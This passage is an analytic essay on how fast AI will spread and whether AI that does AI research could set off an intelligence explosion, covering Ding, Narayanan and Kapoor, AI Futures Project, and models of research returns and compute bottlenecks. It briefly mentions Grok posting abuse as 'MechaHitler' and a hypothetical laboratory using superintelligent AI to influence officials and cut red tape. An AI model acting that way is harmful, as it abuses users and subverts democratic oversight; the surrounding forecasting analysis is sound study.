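Drezner found the history persuasive but thought the theory was of little use to a government. He argued that officials cannot tell in advance which technologies will prove general-purpose, and that acting on the theory would take more foresight than politicians have, since it holds that power shifts begin decades before anyone sees them. He also found the book "devoid of politics", with little about who wins and loses when a technology spreads.

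Ding replied that researchers can identify general-purpose technologies early, if imperfectly, by counting how many technical fields use a technology's vocabulary in their patents. He also thought leaders could use his findings to avoid mistakes, such as turning away Chinese students who would add to America's supply of AI engineers. Beyond that, he said, his job was to explain how technological revolutions change the balance of power, and acting on the explanation was up to policymakers.

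Drezner's point about foresight still has some merit. Two decades ago, many people expected nanotechnology to transform the economy. Some cases are disputed even in hindsight. On most lists of general-purpose technologies, the steam engine represents the first industrial revolution, but Ding's account of Britain relies more on iron machinery.

Wei and Solingen asked how anyone could recognise good skill infrastructure before seeing the results. If a training system counts as effective only because the technology spread, no case could contradict the theory. Ding conceded that he had not specified which arrangements work. They have changed from evening lectures to computer science degrees, but they still serve to spread engineering knowledge more widely. He suggested that decentralised systems might adapt best. But his comparison of American and Chinese universities commits him to a forecast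 that could prove wrong.

David Kang, another reviewer, thought population was a simpler explanation for why Japan did not match the United States. Japan had far fewer people, so it would have needed much higher output per person to match the American economy. China has four times the American population and needs only a quarter of American output per person to do so. Ding answered that he measures power by economic size and efficiency together, because a state with a large population must also spend heavily on welfare and domestic security.

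How strong a rival looks depends heavily on the measure. Suppose we multiply a country's total output by its output per person, each as a share of the American figure. Japan at its peak scores about 60% (0.71 × 0.85). Ding puts China's total output at about 65% of America's. China has four times as many people, so its output per person is about 16% of America's and its score is only 11%. This makes China a much weaker rival than Japan was, although American defence planners worry about China and did not expect to fight Japan in the 1990s. A measure of long-run economic leadership may be a poor guide to who could win a war.

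Atkinson made a similar objection on the ITIF podcast, saying that a country could use AI to make its insurance companies and rubbish collection very productive and still lose a war because it could not make drones and missiles. Ding replied that he does not want governments to abandon leading sectors. He also cited *Engines of Power* (2021), his paper with Allan Dafoe, which describes how electricity strengthened armed forces through communications and logistics rather than through a super-weapon. But Atkinson was worried about industrial capacity, and better logistics would not make up for being unable to manufacture missiles.

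### What Ding has said about self-improving AI

Ding's theory concerns contests that last for decades. He dates AI's start as a general-purpose technology to 2012, when the image-recognition system AlexNet showed how well deep learning could work. If AI's delay matched the four decades he gives for electricity, it would last until 2052, though he thinks such delays have shortened a little. He told ECIPE that he did not expect a huge effect on productivity before 2030, even in the country that adopts AI earliest.

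The theory also treats economic leadership as the route to military and political influence, but a state that could use AI to disable a rival's defences would not need to lead economically first. Ding's evidence comes from technologies that could not design their own successors, so it cannot show what would happen with one that could.

He has discussed that possibility in public at least twice. In December 2024, he told The New Bazaar that people could "reasonably" think AI is different because AI systems might help laboratories build better ones. He still expected commercial use to be "a little messier than that", since people would have to monitor the systems, deploy them and reorganise around them. Later in the interview, he described a scenario he had heard from American national security specialists, in which AI improves so suddenly that a country gains the equivalent of 100 million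 programmers and a decisive military advantage. He said this "deviates pretty greatly" from his own picture, but he did not consider either view definitively right or wrong. He wanted policymakers to hear both his reasoning, which is based on how similar technologies behaved in the past, and that of his critics, which is based on what they see inside AI laboratories.

Ding sounded less patient by May 2026, after Anthropic published a paper warning that a government could put new AI capabilities into military use within weeks. In ChinAI, he called the company's assumptions dogma. He said he had heard since 2017 that AGI was two years away, and joked that it was "always two years away from being two years away". But he granted that AI could differ from earlier general-purpose technologies, "especially if recursive self-improvement accelerates capabilities development and diffusion".

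Ding responded to that possibility by citing an experiment at OpenAI, in which three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI output, and their main job became designing the environments and feedback loops in which AI agents worked. He argued that if three people at an AI company had to change how they worked this much, a whole economy or army would need far longer to adapt.

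That is a good argument about economies and armies, but the three engineers did reorganise, and an AI laboratory is much closer in size to their group than to an army. One reader, who said Ding's book had shaped their view of AI's diffusion, commented under the newsletter that Ding had dismissed recursive self-improvement apart from a single sentence. The OpenAI example supports Ding's view that AI will take time to spread into use, but it doesn't show what a laboratory could do with a much better system in the meantime.

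## Does slow diffusion still limit AI's effects if the models improve very fast?

Ding's history leaves open what happens when the technology improves very fast, but Narayanan and Kapoor address that case. In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they predicted that AI would take decades to transform the economy and society, and said their reasoning applies "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up".

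### The argument, premise by premise

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a new method must pass through several stages before it changes the economy, and that each stage has its own speed limit. Suppose a laboratory makes ten years' progress in a week on software that detects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A hospital that wants the software must still connect it to patient records, test it on its own patients, train the nurses and agree on who is liable for a mistake. The laboratory's faster progress doesn't shorten any of these steps.

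Adoption also limits how fast the technology can improve. In his slides, Narayanan claims that models have finished learning from the internet and must now learn by doing. But people won't let a product do much of a job until it is good, and it needs practice on the job to improve. How long this takes depends on how much harm a mistake can do. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, mastered chess after only hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software could drive in harder conditions and collect better data, but they took more than two decades. Losing a chess game harms no one, but a crash can kill people, so developers could make each round of testing only a little more ambitious than the last.

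AI's benefits and risks arise mostly when people deploy it, so hospital managers, insurers, judges and regulators can all delay a system before it helps or harms anyone.

The last premise is that a system can't remove external limits by redesigning itself. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that many limits on AI's power "are (and should be)" external, which is partly a forecast and partly advice. A government could ignore the advice and remove one of these limits by giving an AI system control of its power grid.

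These premises support a long delay better than they support a small effect. Suppose a hospital upgrades its software every two years. If AI progress becomes ten times faster, the hospital can keep the same schedule and still get what used to be twenty years of improvement with each upgrade. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that bigger changes need more retraining and more new rules, and that software that has never been used on a ward won't really be twenty years better. The second point depends on the claim that AI must learn from real use, so that claim matters more to the argument than it first appears.

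### Why they analyse power instead of intelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the single scale of intelligence that forecasts of an intelligence explosion often use, which places future AI systems far above animals and even the cleverest human. They think intelligence is poorly defined, especially across species, and that power is what matters. In a summary that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they split intelligence into capability and power to rebut the idea that "superintelligent" AI would make human labour superfluous.

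Narayanan and Kapoor think people are powerful because of their tools, and that AI is one of those tools. Better AI therefore makes people more capable too, so the fair comparison for an AI system is a trained team that also uses AI. They expect few tasks to resemble chess, in which sheer computation lets a machine far outperform people. They give election forecasting as an example of a different kind of task. Much of the error in those forecasts comes from chance, so they think trained teams with simple software are already close to the best possible forecast.

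AI Futures Project replied that a vague concept can still capture an obvious difference: nobody can say whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but he was cleverer than a tree shrew. The group also saw no reason why today's best humans should mark the limit of what is possible. Forecasting, for example, has improved since the 1980s, as researchers identified unusually good forecasters and then found better ways to combine their predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this missed their point, since they had never claimed that human ability was fixed.

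Intelligence alone doesn't give people power. The podcaster Dwarkesh, in *the mistake of conflating intelligence*, points out that physicists do not run the world. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, while a president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept the government's authority. Dwarkesh is not entirely reassured by this, because he expects automated firms to beat everyone else through ordinary competition, without any single AI having to outwit humanity.

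The weak point is the assumption that everyone will have similar AI. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra asked Narayanan whether AI might learn to run a successful company. They discussed how success in business requires an edge over competitors, which Narayanan doubted any AI could provide, because the competitors could use copies of the same AI. That is true of a product on general sale, but if only one company has the system, its staff could have a large edge over everyone else's. This part of the normal-technology argument therefore depends on fast diffusion to rivals, even though the rest is about slow diffusion into use.

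### The evidence from hospitals and courts

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that adoption is slow where mistakes can do serious harm. They cite their earlier study of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting which defendants would reoffend and which children were at risk of abuse. Most of the tools relied on decades-old statistical methods. Few used more complex machine learning, and none used transformers, the design behind today's language models.

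Narayanan and Kapoor attribute much of this lag to safety, because developers struggle to predict how a complex model will behave in every situation. For example, a sepsis-prediction tool from the medical-records company Epic seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Regulators add to the delay, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to stay slow wherever the stakes are high.

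This evidence has two problems. Agencies may keep using old methods because newer ones predict a person's future hardly any better, in which case caution explains little of the lag. And the sepsis tool reached hospitals even though it worked badly, which is a good argument for caution but also suggests that hospitals are less cautious than the theory requires.

AI Futures Project considers the examples out of date. A hospital had to buy the sepsis tool, connect it to its computers and train its staff, but a doctor can just open a chatbot. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and a doctor on its team found the figure plausible. It argues that language models are general and humanlike enough for people to consult them as a lawyer consults a paralegal, often without their employer's permission.

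Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such surveys combine very different uses. In an American Medical Association survey, a majority of doctors used AI, but that included transcribing their notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Even that use seems reasonable to them, since an unreliable assistant can still catch errors and the doctor remains responsible. The two groups' numbers are hard to compare, but a doctor's private use of a chatbot is adoption by an individual, and we can infer little from it about how soon a hospital will let AI make decisions.

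### Are a few bold adopters enough?

AI Futures Project objects more strongly that the most aggressive adopters will set the speed, so the pace of the average hospital may not matter. For example, in 2025 an update led the chatbot Grok to call itself "MechaHitler" and post abuse for hours. Its owner briefly took it offline and then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it questions.

In the debate with Narayanan, Cotra argued that how soon AI first has explosive consequences depends on the boldest users, especially those with harmful aims, who don't wait for regulators. The most conservative adopters, in fields such as medicine and law, determine how soon AI takes over every last job. Cotra and Narayanan could both be right about their own question, and a forecast that full automation is decades away would be no evidence of when the first explosive consequences will come.

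In the AI Futures Project's scenario, only three groups need to adopt AI early: the laboratories that build it, governments (especially politicians and their staff) and armed forces. Fast adoption is most plausible in the laboratories, which face little regulation and know how to use their own products. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff wrote their own code in its first years, later copied short pieces from chatbots, and by 2025–2026 had agents that could write whole files. These changes took about four years, compared with the roughly four decades American factories needed to reorganise around electric motors.

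The evidence about governments and armies is thinner. AI Futures Project cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI at least several times a week. It also cites contracts worth $800 million that the US Defense Department signed with four AI companies in 2025. But the employees may only be doing routine work faster, such as drafting memos, which wouldn't give a government new powers, and the contracts don't show that soldiers have changed how they fight.

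Narayanan accepts that things may move quickly inside AI companies, but he told Cotra that the effect on the rest of the world would be gradual whatever happened there. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay on the limits of fast takeoff, argues that the companies can't ignore the outside world for long. Training the best models costs so much that they must eventually justify the expense, and selling AI to a wide range of customers is one of the main ways to do so. This ties them only loosely to the wider economy, because customers often pay for software long before they have reorganised around it. A company could also live on investors' money for a few years, which may be long enough if self-improvement is fast.

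### Attackers do not need to reorganise

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves exempted one group from the diffusion argument in a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) asked whether AI is normal. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, he agreed that AI would affect jobs slowly but thought its risks were abnormal enough to justify "extraordinary" government action, such as stopping companies from selling dangerous systems.

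In their answer, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan separate two arguments that readers had often merged. Their argument about jobs depends on slow diffusion, but their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. They point out that an attacker can cause harm without the slow process of organisational adoption. So the theory's best-known advocates don't claim that slow diffusion limits what a hacker or terrorist can do. The same must be true of a state that uses AI to break into a rival's computers.

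For these dangers, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, over nonproliferation, which tries to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands. Nonproliferation works to some extent for nuclear weapons because bomb-makers need enriched uranium, but there is no comparable material for AI. Kapoor and Narayanan think rivals can match the best models within months. To prevent this, a government would have to restrict open-weight models and even paid access to capable ones, and they fear such controls would keep growing. They would rather see money spent on finding flaws in the software of hospitals and power grids, and on screening orders for synthetic DNA.

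Kapoor and Narayanan are encouraged by the history of computer security. For years, automated tools have found software flaws on a scale no person could match. Although anyone could download these tools, they came to be used mainly for defence, partly because defenders have deeper access to the systems they protect. The two concede that in the internet's early days, teenagers could take down major websites, and they expect AI to put many poorly defended institutions at real risk.

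Kapoor and Narayanan's confidence in resilience is hard to reconcile with their own account of diffusion. In that account, schools, hospitals and small government offices adopt technology slowly, but resilience requires them to adopt new defences before attackers strike. If AI improves very fast, slow diffusion gives the attacker more time. The security tools are also a reassuring precedent only because both sides had them, so they don't show what would happen if one actor had a much better system that nobody else could obtain. Kapoor and Narayanan do accept that modest measures, such as testing models before release, could give defenders a useful head start.

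### Can AI learn without years of real-world use?

AI Futures Project does not think the slow development of self-driving cars reveals a general speed limit for AI. A teenager learns to drive in a few months of irregular practice, sometimes with only ten or twenty hours at the wheel. The group thinks self-driving cars took decades to learn because current AI needs far more examples than people do. It sees no reason why that should remain true, or why AI should stop improving once it matches human data efficiency.

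Cotra described how simulated practice might reduce the amount of real-world training an AI system needs. Ten million rounds of practice on video games and other simulated tasks might teach a system so much about learning that it could become a lawyer with only 10,000 real examples instead of ten million. Companies could run most of the practice on their own computers.

Narayanan replied that such transfer from simulations to messy tasks would count against his view. But he wants people to distinguish tasks by how much harm an error does, as well as by how easily developers can collect data. AI can be very good at tasks like writing research reports, where a poor result wastes an afternoon, and still be unready for tasks like shopping, where a wrong purchase wastes money.

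Even if an AI learned to drive in twenty hours, the company that built it would have to prove that it was safe. Suppose human drivers cause one death for every 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that the AI is no worse, the company would need about 300 million miles without a death. If a test car covers 100,000 miles a year, a fleet of 1,000 cars would need three years. A fleet of 10,000 would need less than four months, but it would expose far more people to an unproven driver each day. The testing would take just as long however quickly the AI learned, unless regulators came to trust simulations. But this delay applies only where somebody insists on testing, and a company that uses AI to write its own software can set its own standard of proof.

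This disagreement was more fundamental than either side's first essay suggested. Later in 2025 the two groups published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and do virtually everything people can do, but faster and more cheaply. Both groups agreed that AI would be a broadly normal technology before that point, and that if anyone developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, the result would not be normal at all.

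Narayanan and Kapoor signed because they don't think a laboratory can build such a system on its own. In their view, whether something counts as AGI depends on both the system and its surroundings, and reaching AGI would take a long period of real-world feedback. Their claim that the speed of progress in methods doesn't matter therefore depends on whether better methods alone can produce an AI that adapts to new work as well as people do. They agree that their framework would no longer be useful if better methods could do this.

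### Can AI remove the obstacles to its own adoption?

In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2025) argues that better AI makes the remaining human obstacles more important. If AI produces good ideas for drugs ten times faster, the limit becomes how fast the US Food and Drug Administration can approve the drugs. Other limits include energy supplies and employees who hate AI.

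Cowen also appeals to cost disease, the tendency of sectors with slow productivity growth to take up a rising share of the economy. In a society that wants equal amounts of software and care, 100 workers might start out split evenly between the two. If AI then makes software workers ten times as productive, about 91 of the 100 must work in care to keep the amounts equal, and output of each rises by only about 82%. Even if software needed no workers, output could only double, because 100 people would provide care instead of 50.

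Another of Cowen's arguments comes from the O-ring model in economics, which describes kinds of work where the weakest performer determines how well the whole team does. Once AI is very good, the weakest performers will be the people, and much of any further improvement in the AI will be wasted. Cowen guesses that AI will add half a percentage point a year to economic growth. If growth would otherwise be 2% a year, the economy would be about 22% larger after 40 years than without AI.

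That forecast is about national income, and Cowen makes an exception that matters more for power. He says extra intelligence is still useful for specialised calculations that a machine can do without human colleagues. Breaking a code or looking for flaws in a rival's software might be examples.

The Technologik essay similarly argues that when AI does 95% of a process, the last 5% can still limit its speed. If the AI's part takes no time and the human part takes as long as before, the process runs 20 times faster, and a year's work takes under three weeks. If people still do half the work, it runs only twice as fast. So how much a bottleneck limits speed depends on how much of the work people still do. *AI 2027* accepts that partly automated research will speed up only moderately, and expects the dramatic change when AI can do all of it.

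Whether AI can remove bottlenecks depends on what kind they are. A developer can remove some of them alone. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users were using them on any given day. Then GPT-5 began to choose the right model automatically, and use rose sharply. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this as evidence that diffusion is slow, but it also shows that a design change can quickly remove an obstacle within the product.

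Other obstacles lie with the customer. Narayanan and Kapoor note that OpenAI has sent its own engineers to work with the tractor maker John Deere and with farmers, to fit AI into jobs such as deciding how much pesticide to use. A more capable AI might do much of that work itself. Technologik's author doubts that this would make the change sudden, since people also have to adopt any way around a bottleneck. In the 1990s Indian drug companies got around Western bottlenecks by inventing much cheaper ways to make medicines, but the change still took years of trials and dealings with regulators.

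Laws and vested interests are harder still to overcome. The AI Futures Project suggests that a laboratory with superintelligent AI could use it to influence officials and cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor's example of air traffic control is a good reply, since ignorance of the benefits isn't what delays its modernisation. They also observe that in competitive fields such as law, gains from AI lead to an arms race. If both sides' lawyers can write twice as many briefs, neither side is better off. A laboratory that lobbied with AI would presumably face opponents who did the same, but that would protect the public only if the opponents' AI were nearly as good.

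Technologik then describes a hypothetical economy in which AI agents do almost all their business with one another. Someone asks for a cure for Alzheimer's disease, and agents hire other agents to build data centres, mine copper and generate power. Such an economy could grow very fast without waiting for consumers to change their habits, although it would still need land, permits and time to build things. According to Technologik, there is no runaway scenario as long as the agents follow instructions, because all the activity serves some person's goal. That is a reason to worry less about the agents, but the person instructing them might still want something more threatening than a cure.

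### What would change Narayanan's mind?

Narayanan has named several observations that would count against his view. One is a useful skill, such as driving or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client, that developers build mostly in a laboratory and that works outside it. Another is an agent reliable enough to plan a wedding, even if it is too slow and expensive to sell.

Cotra proposed a third test, which is whether AI systems inside the AI companies are quickly gaining authority, doing the work of team leaders, handling purchases and moving large sums of money. Narayanan said that if outsiders could see inside the companies and found this happening, it would be "really strong evidence" and would substantially change his views.

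In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor thought the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. Some evidence since then suggests it has moved closer. By August 2026, Anthropic had handed about a quarter of its research and development to AI, which partly meets Cotra's test, although the figure doesn't cover purchases or money.

In May 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues examined Google's report that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. They found that the prompt ran to thousands of lines and that Google had not checked whether the agents copied existing code. But they accepted that the experiment added to "mounting evidence" that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

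Narayanan and Kapoor say their real disagreement with their critics is not about self-improvement, because they think outside obstacles would keep it from producing superintelligence. But in a footnote to their guide, they admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if someone achieves recursive self-improvement. They agree with *AI 2027* that rapid progress in secret would be dangerous and that companies should publish what their latest systems can do.

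## Can AI that does AI research set off an acceleration?

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that recursive self-improvement would make their thesis more likely to be wrong, so it matters whether AI that does AI research would speed up AI progress. Better AI does more research in a day, but each further improvement is harder to find than the last. Researchers have used equations to compare these two effects for several years, and in 2026 they began to get measurements from inside the AI companies.

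### A loop with one adopter

Suppose AI systems do all the research at one company. One of them thinks of a way to train models with less computing power, or compute. Others write the code and test it on small models. If it works, the company uses it to train its next model, which is better at research or cheaper to run. The company then has copies of that model work on the next improvement.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, considers what would happen if a company automated its AI research using only the chips it already had. New chip factories take years to build, but a company can install better software on its existing chips immediately. So if software alone can make progress accelerate, the acceleration could be very quick.

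At each step, only the company itself has to adopt the new model. It doesn't have to wait for hospitals to test the model or regulators to approve it. The company still needs money from investors or customers, and its researchers have to change how they work. But there are only a few thousand of them, and they know the technology better than almost anyone.

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough compute to run the equivalent of 20 million AI researchers. They divide the roughly ten trillion tokens (words or parts of words) that OpenAI could generate in a day by the 500,000 or so that models produced on a set of AI research tasks, in runs of up to eight hours, which the group treats as one researcher's working day. They allow for a tenfold error in either direction. The estimate also assumes that AI as good as a top researcher would need no more compute to run than today's models,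 and that none of the compute goes to paying customers.

### How r separates acceleration from slowdown

The simplest model of the loop has one equation:

A = R^r

A is the quality of the company's AI software, R is all the research effort that has gone into it so far, and r is the returns to research effort. If r is 2, doubling the total effort doubles the quality of the software twice, so it becomes four times as good.

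To double A, the company must multiply R by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. But if AI does all the research on fixed hardware, software that is twice as good also gets through twice as much research per day. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

times as long as the last. When r is 1.5, a doubling needs 59% more effort than the previous one, but the research goes twice as fast, so it takes only 79% of the time. After about ten doublings, the software is a thousand times better and progress is ten times faster.

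Chan and colleagues cite estimates that software improvements currently double the efficiency of AI training about every 4.5 months. If the first doubling takes that long, the model gives these results:

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Doublings until progress is ten times faster | Time until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 119% | Never happens | |
| 1 | 100% | Never happens | |
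| 1.2 | 89% | 20 | About 3 years |
| 1.5 | 79% | 10 | About 20 months |
| 1.9 | 72% | 7 | About 14 months |

The table assumes that r stays the same, but r must eventually fall below 1 because a chip can do only a limited number of calculations. At r = 1.2, progress becomes ten times faster only after the software has improved a millionfold. Nobody knows whether that much improvement is possible on existing chips.

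In their supplement, Chan and colleagues use a slightly more detailed model, in which r is λ divided by β. Here λ measures how much faster progress goes when more researchers work at the same time, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. They take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the last, and progress reaches ten times today's pace after 8.5 doublings, or about 17 months.

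The simple model sets λ at 1. With the same r of 1.39, it takes about 12 doublings and 23 months. The 17-month estimate is shorter because it uses a λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Most models of research assume that doubling researchers makes progress less than twice as fast, since people duplicate one another's work. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes λ as at most 1 for this reason. The 17-month estimate may therefore be too short, but in both models progress accelerates whenever r is above 1.

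### How good are the estimates of r?

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r from historical data for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. For language models, the paper gives a 90% probability that r is between 1.07 and 3.21. The ranges for the other two fields extend well below 1, in one case to 0.38.

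Ho and Whitfill used the number of published papers as a measure of research effort, and they acknowledge that it is a poor one. A count of language papers leaves out ideas from other fields. For instance, language models rely on "residual connections", a technique that owes much to work on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of software improvement for each field, so they had to assume steady progress.

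They then tried a different measure, based on OpenAI's growth from 2022 to 2025. The company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the software efficiency of language models grew about threefold. If compute counts for two-thirds of research effort and staff for one-third, effort grew slightly faster than software improved. That puts r at about 0.96, this time just below the threshold of 1.

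Some biases push the estimates up. Software improved while companies were also using far more compute, and some inventions, such as the transformer, help large models much more than small ones, so the same researchers might have found less with a fixed stock of chips. But most studies ignore improvements that companies make after a model's main training, which pushes the estimates down.

A more basic problem is that economists developed the model for whole economies, where research effort grows by a few per cent a year, whereas an automated laboratory might increase its effort a hundredfold in a year or two. The model also puts no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. It predicts that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress in five minutes, even though they would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

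### Would the researchers run out of compute?

A company with a thousand times as many researchers but the same chips cannot run a thousand times as many experiments. How much this matters depends on how well careful thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, extra researchers can make up for a shortage of compute, but if it is below 1, the shortage increasingly limits what they can achieve.

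*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As compute became much cheaper relative to wages, the companies bought far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, that puts σ at about 2.6, so researchers could largely do without extra compute.

But an experiment from 2016 may be a poor guide to a model thousands of times larger. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the calculation, counting how many experiments close to the size of its best models a company could afford. These had become more expensive relative to wages because the models had grown so much. This time they estimated σ at about zero, which would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments. In that case an explosion is possible only if ideas get easier to find as software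 improves, which they consider implausible.

The same 27 data points thus support opposite conclusions, and one important input is largely a guess. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a single news report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites another estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments used 90% of R&D compute and final training runs only 10%.

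Ho and Whitfill consider a middle case, in which σ is exactly 1 and compute makes up two-thirds of research effort. Extra AI researchers then increase only the remaining third, so the effective value of r falls to a third of their estimates, from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6, and the acceleration dies out.

Better software might also reduce the compute that experiments need, as Forethought argues. That helps if small experiments are informative. But if experiments must be nearly as large as the next model, a company will use the same efficiency gains to build a larger model, and the experiments will grow with it.

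Even a firm bottleneck can allow a large speed-up. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* works through a standard formula in which σ is about 0.83. With unlimited superintelligent researchers and no additional compute, software progress would become about 30 times faster, so a year's progress would take about 12 days. Progress would then stay at that speed, so this is not an explosion in the mathematical sense.

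### Tasks that only people can do

In Technologik's arithmetic, the speed-up is limited to 20-fold if people still do 5% of the work. If AI takes over enough of the rest that people do only 1%, the limit rises to 100-fold. So this kind of bottleneck need not stop an acceleration if AI keeps taking over the remaining tasks quickly enough.

Tadepalli (2026) models this in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. In the model, an acceleration requires both capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do) and efficiency (the amount of research AI does per chip) to rise. If only efficiency improves, the company gets more AI labour, but the tasks that people still have to do limit progress. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same AI labour over more tasks. Each kind of improvement has its own version of r, and both must be above 1.

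Tadepalli measured capability by the length of tasks, in human working time, that AI models complete in half of their attempts. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has found that this length doubles every four to seven months. Tadepalli's best estimate of the returns is 3.45 for capability but only 1.07 for efficiency. In simulations that accounted for the uncertainty, an explosion occurred 49% of the time.

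The largest source of that uncertainty is how fast AI efficiency is improving, and published estimates of that rate differ tenfold. In Tadepalli's model, an explosion never happened with the slowest fifth of plausible rates and happened 85% of the time with the fastest fifth. The model leaves out possible shortages of compute for experiments or training, which would make an explosion less likely. It also keeps the number of chips fixed, although companies keep buying more.

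Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself without more staff or compute. They measure AI progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In their model, AI progress sustains its own acceleration if each additional point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. From engineers' reports, they estimate the actual gain at about 9%, which is about 60% of that threshold, though the loop appears to be getting stronger.

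They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and several inputs are weak. For example, they assume that research effort has tripled each year, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Two members of the team say in a METR (2026) note that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The same paper explains why an acceleration might stop early. Suppose training a model involves two steps that each take half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that step's compute to zero, training would still need half as much compute as before. Progress would surge for a while and then slow down until AI learned to improve the other step too.

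Two feedback loops that are each too weak to cause an acceleration can be strong enough together. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek examined this with a model of software research, hardware research and the wider economy in their July 2026 paper *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* According to Chan and colleagues, the model shows that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could produce explosive growth despite bottlenecks. This result only concerns what is possible, because there are no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

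Cunningham and colleagues describe a version of this model in which better AI brings in money, which buys more chips, which produce better AI. If the software loop has 60% of the strength it needs, this second loop could supply the rest. But unlike the software loop, it needs customers, or at least investors who expect customers. Slow diffusion could therefore hold back AI progress itself if the software loop is too weak on its own.

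### How long does one turn of the loop take?

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, as if a slightly better model started helping as soon as someone had the idea for it. In practice, the company has to train the model first, which can take three months or more. Ord calls the time each loop takes the generation time, and shows that it makes a surprisingly large difference.

Suppose a model's research ability starts at 1 and grows by the square of its current level each generation, and a generation lasts three months. If improvement is continuous, ability becomes infinite after three months. But if each new model must finish training before it contributes, ability goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42 and 1,806 by the end of the year, which is extremely fast growth but still finite. Ord proves that growth can reach infinity only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly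 enough.

No one in the field expects anything literally infinite. Ord's result points to one possible limit. If better software can't shorten the time needed to train and test a model, each generation may improve more than the last, but new generations won't arrive any faster. Companies may get around this by continuing to improve a model after its main training. More efficient training could also finish sooner, although a company might prefer to spend the same three months on a better model.

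In this kind of growth, a rival trailing by a few months could be a generation behind, and the gap between generations would be growing. Long training runs therefore make advances less frequent but do much less to limit how far a leader can get ahead.

### What the AI companies have measured

These questions were no longer purely theoretical by August 2026, when AI was doing 26% of Anthropic's R&D work on its own. Chan and colleagues also report that AI's share of the code Anthropic approved rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The code figure is much higher partly because writing code is only one part of R&D. Anthropic distinguishes engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing training, from research, which involves deciding what to try.

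In September, OpenAI published a report on research acceleration that includes a chart of how much the median researcher's AI agents cost per day. The figure rose from close to zero in February to about $600 by late August, according to the programmer Simon Willison, who reproduced the chart (Willison, 2026). Over 250 working days, $600 a day would be $150,000 a year for the median researcher. This is good evidence that OpenAI finds the agents useful, but spending measures how much AI labour the company uses, and we can't infer from it how much faster the research goes.

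Measures of output have similar problems. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were adding about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. METR researcher Thomas Kwa started a discussion of what this implies, in which one participant wrote that easier coding lets a team test more product ideas but that good ones turn up about as often as before.

People's own estimates are lower. METR (2026) surveyed technical workers, who typically said that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier studies in which people overestimated how much AI helped them.

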